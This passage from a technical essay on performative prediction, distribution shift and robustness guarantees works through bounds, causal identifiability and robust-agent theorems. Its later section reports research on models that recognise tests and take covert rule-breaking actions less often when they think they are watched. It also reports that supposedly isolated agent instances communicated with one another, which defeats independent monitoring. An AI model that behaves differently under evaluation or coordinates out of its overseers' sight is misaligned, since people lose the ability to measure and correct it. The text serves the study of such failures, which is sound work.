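Records from ordinary use sometimes reveal a model's influence without such experiments. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, treat the prediction as another cause of the outcome, as in the example of home visits. They want to know the average outcome for people with features x if someone sets their prediction to ŷ:

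M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

Here "do" means that someone sets the prediction instead of observing it. If this average varies with ŷ, the predictor's mechanism is linked to P(Y|X).

A model normally gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Suppose the outcome is x + 0.2ŷ, and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x. The outcome in every record is then 1.2x. The formulas 1.2x and 1.2ŷ fit the records just as well as the true one, however many records there are. If a new model predicts 0 for everyone, the true outcome is x, but the first formula gives 1.2x and the second gives 0. Adding the prediction as an input can therefore make forecasts worse than leaving it out.

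Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of a deterministic prediction is not identifiable without further assumptions, and describe three conditions under which it is.

One is randomness in the predictions. The new model's predictions must then lie within the range that the old model gave to similar people, so small random changes support only small extrapolations. Some systems already add noise to protect privacy, but regulation prevents lenders from varying interest rates at random.

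An analyst can also separate the prediction's effect from the features' direct effect when the deployed model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. If the model predicts x + x², for example, and the recorded outcomes follow 1.2x + 0.2x², an analyst who knows that the direct effect of x is linear can attribute the whole x² term to the prediction. She then gets an effect of 0.2 for the prediction and a direct effect of exactly x. If x² also had a direct effect on the outcome, she would get the wrong answer and couldn't detect the mistake from the records.

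The third is a prediction with only a few possible values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". As with Wisconsin's dropout labels, a jump in outcomes at a cutoff reveals the label's effect. That result extends to people far from the cutoff only if the label has the same effect on everyone. The method based on a complex model needs a similar assumption, that the effects of the features and the prediction are additive.

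Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census data with a simulated effect of predictions on income. When the deployed model was linear and deterministic, including its predictions as an input increased the error. When the deployed model had random noise, squared features or rounded predictions, including its predictions reduced the error to that of a model trained directly on the new data. With 200,000 training cases, a little noise was enough. The experiments show that the method works when its conditions hold, but not how often they hold in practice.

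The method works only for outcome performativity, so it can't detect gaming or the changes in arrivals that swapping the predictions can reveal. It also needs a record of each prediction, which few public data sets include.

### Scores from a single data set

The trace comparison needs only one data set, and it flagged the whitening filter, which halved the stronger of two signals. But a system without a fitted filter could have produced the same numbers.

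Two other systems could produce exactly the same records. In one, the supposed outputs came first, as two equally strong signals, and an amplifier doubled the first to produce the supposed inputs. In the other, one recorder captured two hidden signals unchanged while another doubled the first. The score is the same in all three cases, so it can indicate a fitted mechanism, a wrong causal direction or a hidden cause, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

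An experiment would show whether the filter is real, because doubling the first input would double the first output if it is and would change nothing in the other two cases. Even if the filter is real, the engineer might have picked it by luck, and only a change in the signals would test that.

| Test | Data needed | Route detected |
|---|---|---|
| Change one mechanism and let the others adapt | Experiments on each mechanism, each run until the system settles | Influence in either direction, including loops |
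| Compare shifts across environments | Inputs and outcomes from many places or periods | Any route that makes mechanisms vary together, without showing which |
| Swap predictions in a pattern | Control over live predictions and a long stream of labelled cases | The model changes which cases arrive |
| Treat the prediction as a cause | Features, predictions and outcomes, with random predictions, a cutoff or a complex model | The model changes outcomes |
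| Score a single data set | One set of inputs and outputs | The inputs shaped the mechanism, if the causal direction is right and there is no hidden cause |

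## What a robustness claim has to say when mechanisms are linked

Someone who deploys a model needs a bound on its error when P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, because evidence that the two mechanisms are linked does not show how much harm the link can do. For any loss between 0 and 1, simple arithmetic gives such a bound, whether or not the two shifts are related.

### A bound with two terms

Let e(x) be a predictor's average loss on cases with X = x under the old outcome rule, and e′(x) its average loss under the new one. The change in total error splits into two sums over all values of x:

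new error − old error = Σ [P′(x) − P(x)]·e(x) + Σ P′(x)·[e′(x) − e(x)]

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Because e(x) lies between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most the total variation distance between P(X) and P′(X). For the same reason, e′(x) − e(x) is at most the distance between the old and new versions of P(Y|X=x). Therefore:

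new error ≤ old error + shift in P(X) + average shift in P(Y|X)

With an old error of 5%, an input shift of 0.10 and a mechanism shift of 0.20, the new error is at most 35%. An engineer who assumes covariate shift leaves out the mechanism shift and promises at most 15%.

The error can reach about 35%. Suppose a predictor is always wrong on one type of case, which makes up 5% of the old data, and always right on the rest. If that type grows to 15% of cases, the error rises to 15%. If the outcome rule for the other 85% also changes so that the predictor gets 23.5% of them wrong, the total error is about 35%.

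The bound is often much too high, though. At the second hospital in the earlier example, the share of patients over seventy rose from 0.1 to 0.5, a shift of 0.4, and the error on them rose from 20% to 40%. If their outcome rule shifted by 0.2, the average shift over all patients was 0.1, and the bound is 3.8% + 40% + 10%, or about 54%, while the real error was 21%. Reweighting the old records to match the new ages gives an error of 11%, so only the 10% for the outcome rule has to be added. The total is 21%, which equals the real error in this case.

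In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove a similar bound. Their measure of the input shift is twice the total variation distance, so their version would give 45% instead of 35%. They expected the outcome rules to differ little in practice. That fits one of their examples, a spam filter that moves to a new user, because people mostly agree on what counts as spam. But spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, so a kind of message that used to be harmless can become a sign of spam.

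They also show how to estimate the input shift without outcome labels, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best classifier mislabels 45% of each group, the estimated shift is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10. The classifier must come from a family that covers the ways two candidate predictors can disagree. This restriction avoids measuring the full distance between the distributions, which cannot in general be estimated accurately from finite samples.

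The remaining term, for outcomes, is λ in this version of the bound. It is the combined error on old and new data of the single predictor that does best on both. If every outcome reverses while the inputs stay the same, the classifier detects no shift, but a predictor that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time. The bound is still valid because λ is 1, but nobody could know that from the inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that a meaningful bound needs a term for each shift. Later work, such as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), continues research on measuring the shifts together.

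A known link between the two shifts can sometimes replace the missing labels. If records from many hospitals show that the outcome rule never shifts more than twice as far as the input distribution, an input shift of 0.10 limits the outcome shift to 0.20, and the 35% can be calculated from the inputs alone. Jin and colleagues used a relationship of this kind to predict the results of psychology experiments at new sites. The relationship must also hold at the next site, which past records cannot guarantee.

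### When someone chooses the shift

Robustness tests often apply random changes and report the average error. That average is a poor guide if the people or programs affected by a system choose the changes. In the earlier lending example, the cutoff is 0.5 and applicants can move their scores by up to 0.2. The same limit applies in each row below.

| How scores change | Misjudged applicants |
|---|---|
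| Random amounts of up to 0.2 in either direction | 10% |
| Applicants raise their own scores to get a loan | 20% |
| An opponent moves each score to cause as many mistakes as possible | 40% |

Applicants do not want the lender to make mistakes, but the changes that help them are concentrated where mistakes happen. An opponent who looks for mistakes does even more damage, as the adversary trained against a frozen Go program did.

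Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how targeted changes to tasks affect language-model agents that work on the command line. Their software searched for an assumption behind a successful solution, such as that the agent could write to a certain folder, and then made that assumption false. It kept a changed task only if the original solution failed and another solution worked. Across seven models, the average pass rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. Telling the agents what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss, so some of the difficulty was working out what was wrong.

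Because the researchers selected changes that break a known solution, these drops do not measure the effect of an ordinary software update. If one update in twenty broke an assumption, and each of those reduced performance by 30.7 points, the average loss would be 1.5 points per update. Someone who chose an update that broke an assumption would cause the full 30.7-point loss. Comparisons between the models are also uncertain, because GPT-5.5 helped build the changed tasks and was one of the seven models tested.

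### Guarantees over a class of responses

One way to allow for responses is to list those that seem possible and choose the model with the lowest worst-case risk across them. In the earlier example of graduation predictions, ε measured how strongly a prediction influences a student's outcome, and the best model for ε = 0.2 was θ = 1/3. The performative risk for a given ε is 0.25 − 0.4θ + (1 − 2ε)θ². Suppose the schools know only that ε is between 0 and 0.4. The risk is then highest at ε = 0, and θ = 0.2 minimizes that worst-case risk.

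| Model | Loss if ε = 0 | Loss if ε = 0.2 | Loss if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for ε = 0.2 (θ = 1/3) | 0.228 | 0.183 | 0.139 |
| Best in the worst case (θ = 0.2) | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.178 |

The cautious model guarantees a loss of at most 0.210 and gives up 0.011 if the original estimate of ε was right.

*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) does this without assuming a formula for the response. It starts from a *nominal* distribution map, the modeller's best guess, and considers every map whose data distribution, for each possible model, is within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence ρ of the nominal one. If the true map is in this class, the worst loss over the class is an upper limit on the true performative risk. For a model with a nominal error rate of 5%, the error rate could be up to 8.4% when ρ is 0.01, 13% when ρ is 0.05, and 24% when ρ is 0.2.

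Xue and Sun tested the method on credit records with simulated applicants who responded more or less strongly than the model assumed. The robust model's worst-case advantage was greater when the true response could lie further from the assumed one. In a related experiment, the ordinary performatively optimal model did better when the assumed map was exactly right.

The main difficulty is choosing the radius, which Xue and Sun say is typically hard to do in advance. They suggest setting it from a list of plausible maps or a small sample from the place where the model will be used. Their measure of distance also becomes infinite if people respond in a way that the nominal map treats as impossible. If a lender's nominal map allowed nobody to obtain a certificate, no finite radius would be large enough once one applicant had it. However, the limit for a deployed model depends only on the data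 that this model produces, so an engineer can compare those data with the nominal map's prediction after deployment.

### The price of each guarantee

The two-term bound makes no assumption about how the shifts are linked, so it applies to all the cases in the earlier sections if both shifts can be bounded. Farina and Perdomo's result for no-regret algorithms also holds for any distribution map, but it does not bound the error itself.

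| Claim | What it gives when mechanisms are linked | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Test score on fixed data | The error on cases like those in the test | Covers no change, including changes that the model causes |
| Covariate-shift guarantee | The error for other mixes of inputs, while P(Y\|X) stays fixed | Can fail without any sign in the inputs |
| Guarantee over a class of responses | A limit for every response in the class | Extra loss if the best guess was right, and a class that is hard to choose |
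| Two-term bound | A limit for any two shifts of the stated sizes | Often too high to be useful, and the outcome shift needs labels or an assumption |
| No-regret guarantee | No fixed model does much better on the data that the system produced | No limit on the error or on harm to people |

A lender that can experiment on a few applicants would probably learn more from a guarantee over responses than from the two-term bound, because the experiment shows which responses are realistic. When nobody can estimate the response, the two-term bound at least shows how much a promise of 15% depends on the outcome rule staying fixed.

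### What a robust agent must have learned

A robustness claim can also imply something about what a system has learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

The shifts in the theorem are *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain.

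In a small example, an agent's choices reveal a causal effect. The agent bets on whether Y will be 1 or 0, and wins 1 if it is right. An experimenter forces X to be 1 with probability q and otherwise forces Y to be 0, and tells the agent q. If forcing X to be 1 makes Y = 1 with probability r, the chance that Y = 1 is qr. An optimal agent switches to betting on 1 when qr passes one half, so if it switches at q = 0.625, r must be 0.8. Repeating the test with X forced to be 0 shows whether X affects Y.

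Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of the kind they consider, the optimal choices under all such shifts determine the full causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the agent's utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its choices determine the causal model only approximately. In the betting example, an agent with regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, which puts r between 0.73 and 0.89. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret choices.

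Suppose a disease and a symptom occur together in medical records, and the records fit either causal direction. No method of training on those records alone can guarantee low regret under every shift in both variables, because the behavior of a system that achieved this would reveal the causal direction, which the records don't determine. To make that guarantee, the developer would need an experiment, data from other places or a further assumption. A narrower claim, such as robustness to changes in patients' ages, needs less causal knowledge.

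The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that influences its utility. This holds for a program that labels X-ray images, but not for a bank whose interest rates affect defaults or a robot whose movements determine what it sees next. The 2024 theorem therefore does not cover most of the feedback described in earlier sections. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved an extension to agents whose actions change their environment and to settings with several agents.

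The agent in the 2024 theorem knows which shift has occurred, so its low regret does not ensure low regret when one change brings another that nobody has reported. For example, a system may have a perfect causal model of a hospital as it used to be and know that the patients are now older, but still give bad advice if the treatment has also changed without its knowledge. Richens and Everitt also list selection bias among the shifts that do not fit naturally into their framework.

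Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the state of their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and its transition rule never changes. The agent can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem shows that anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most:

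√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible sub-goals, and its action shows which one it is more likely to achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the transition probability P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.24 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. If P is 0.01 and n is 101, the maximum error is about 0.015, more than P itself, so the agent may treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible and still meet the standard. Agents that pursue only immediate results need not have learned the transition probabilities at all.

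Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that see only part of the state.

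The rules of the environment stay the same in both the 2025 theorem and its experiments. When two robots meet at a doorway, the rules each one faces change whenever the other learns, so the theorem applies to one robot only if the other's policy is fixed. Richens and colleagues also show that succeeding at many goals in one environment takes strictly less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. A high score on a wide range of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system will cope with a shift.

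### Tests that the system can recognise

A test is also an environment, and a system may behave differently if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of real cases, recognises 90% of tests, and never breaks the rule when it recognises one. The tests will show a failure rate of 1%. Running ten times as many tests will only make the estimate of 1% more precise.

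The model's policy can be frozen throughout, but its input contains signs of a test only during testing. If every test contains such signs, reweighting cannot correct the result, because no test case resembles real use. The problem is similar to policy confounding, where an agent relies on a cue that is informative only on its usual route.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In simulated tasks unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers altered how much of this reasoning occurred and found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and its absence increased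 them. This is strong evidence that awareness affects behaviour because it comes from an intervention. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests, so the size of the reduction in real use is unknown.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured how easily six models recognise tests, using 200 prompts from real conversations and 200 from evaluations. A simple linear classifier could separate the two groups from the models' internal activations, even before the models had learned to follow instructions. After the models had trained on example answers, the classifier did better and the models mentioned being tested more often. Prompts from different sources differ in topic and style, so a classifier can separate them even if the model has no general concept of a test.

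Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, confirm that leading models can often recognise evaluations, but find that measurements of this awareness depend on which model wrote the examples of ordinary use. That choice accounted for 11.25% of the variance in their measurements and could change the ranking of the models. A prompt that detected awareness well in one model could do little better than chance on another, so a low awareness score from a single prompt is poor evidence that a model cannot recognise a test.

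### The parts of a claim

A useful robustness claim about a system with linked mechanisms specifies the set of shifts, who may respond, how fast they can respond, and what someone will monitor after deployment. For the complication model at the second hospital, the set of shifts might cover cases where up to half of the patients are over seventy and the model's error on them at most doubles, from 20% to 40%. A claim that mentions only the patients' ages would leave out the change in error.

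The list of those who may respond includes the hospital's staff, who may treat older patients differently, and perhaps other hospitals, which may send different patients. For AI agents, it should include other copies of the same system. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agent instances that people had presumed isolated had communicated with one another, so a claim that treated them as independent would have been wrong. If five instances each miss a problem 10% of the time, all five miss it in one of every 100,000 cases when their errors are independent, but could all miss it in 10% of cases if they coordinate.

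A robustness claim should say how quickly the mechanism responds, because a short trial can miss a slow response, such as staff gradually learning to treat older patients better. It should also say whether the model will be retrained, since a limit derived for a fixed model does not cover retrained versions.

Monitoring has a delay too. Suppose the hospital sees 20 patients aged over seventy each week and learns after 30 days whether each had a complication. With 100 known outcomes, the standard error is 4 to 5 percentage points, enough to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 40%. Collecting them takes about nine weeks, during which doctors may rely on a model that is wrong about two in five of these patients. The hospital could see the change in intake from its age records within a week or two. If treatment there tends to change with the intake, staff could then check the new treatment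 before using the model's predictions for older patients.
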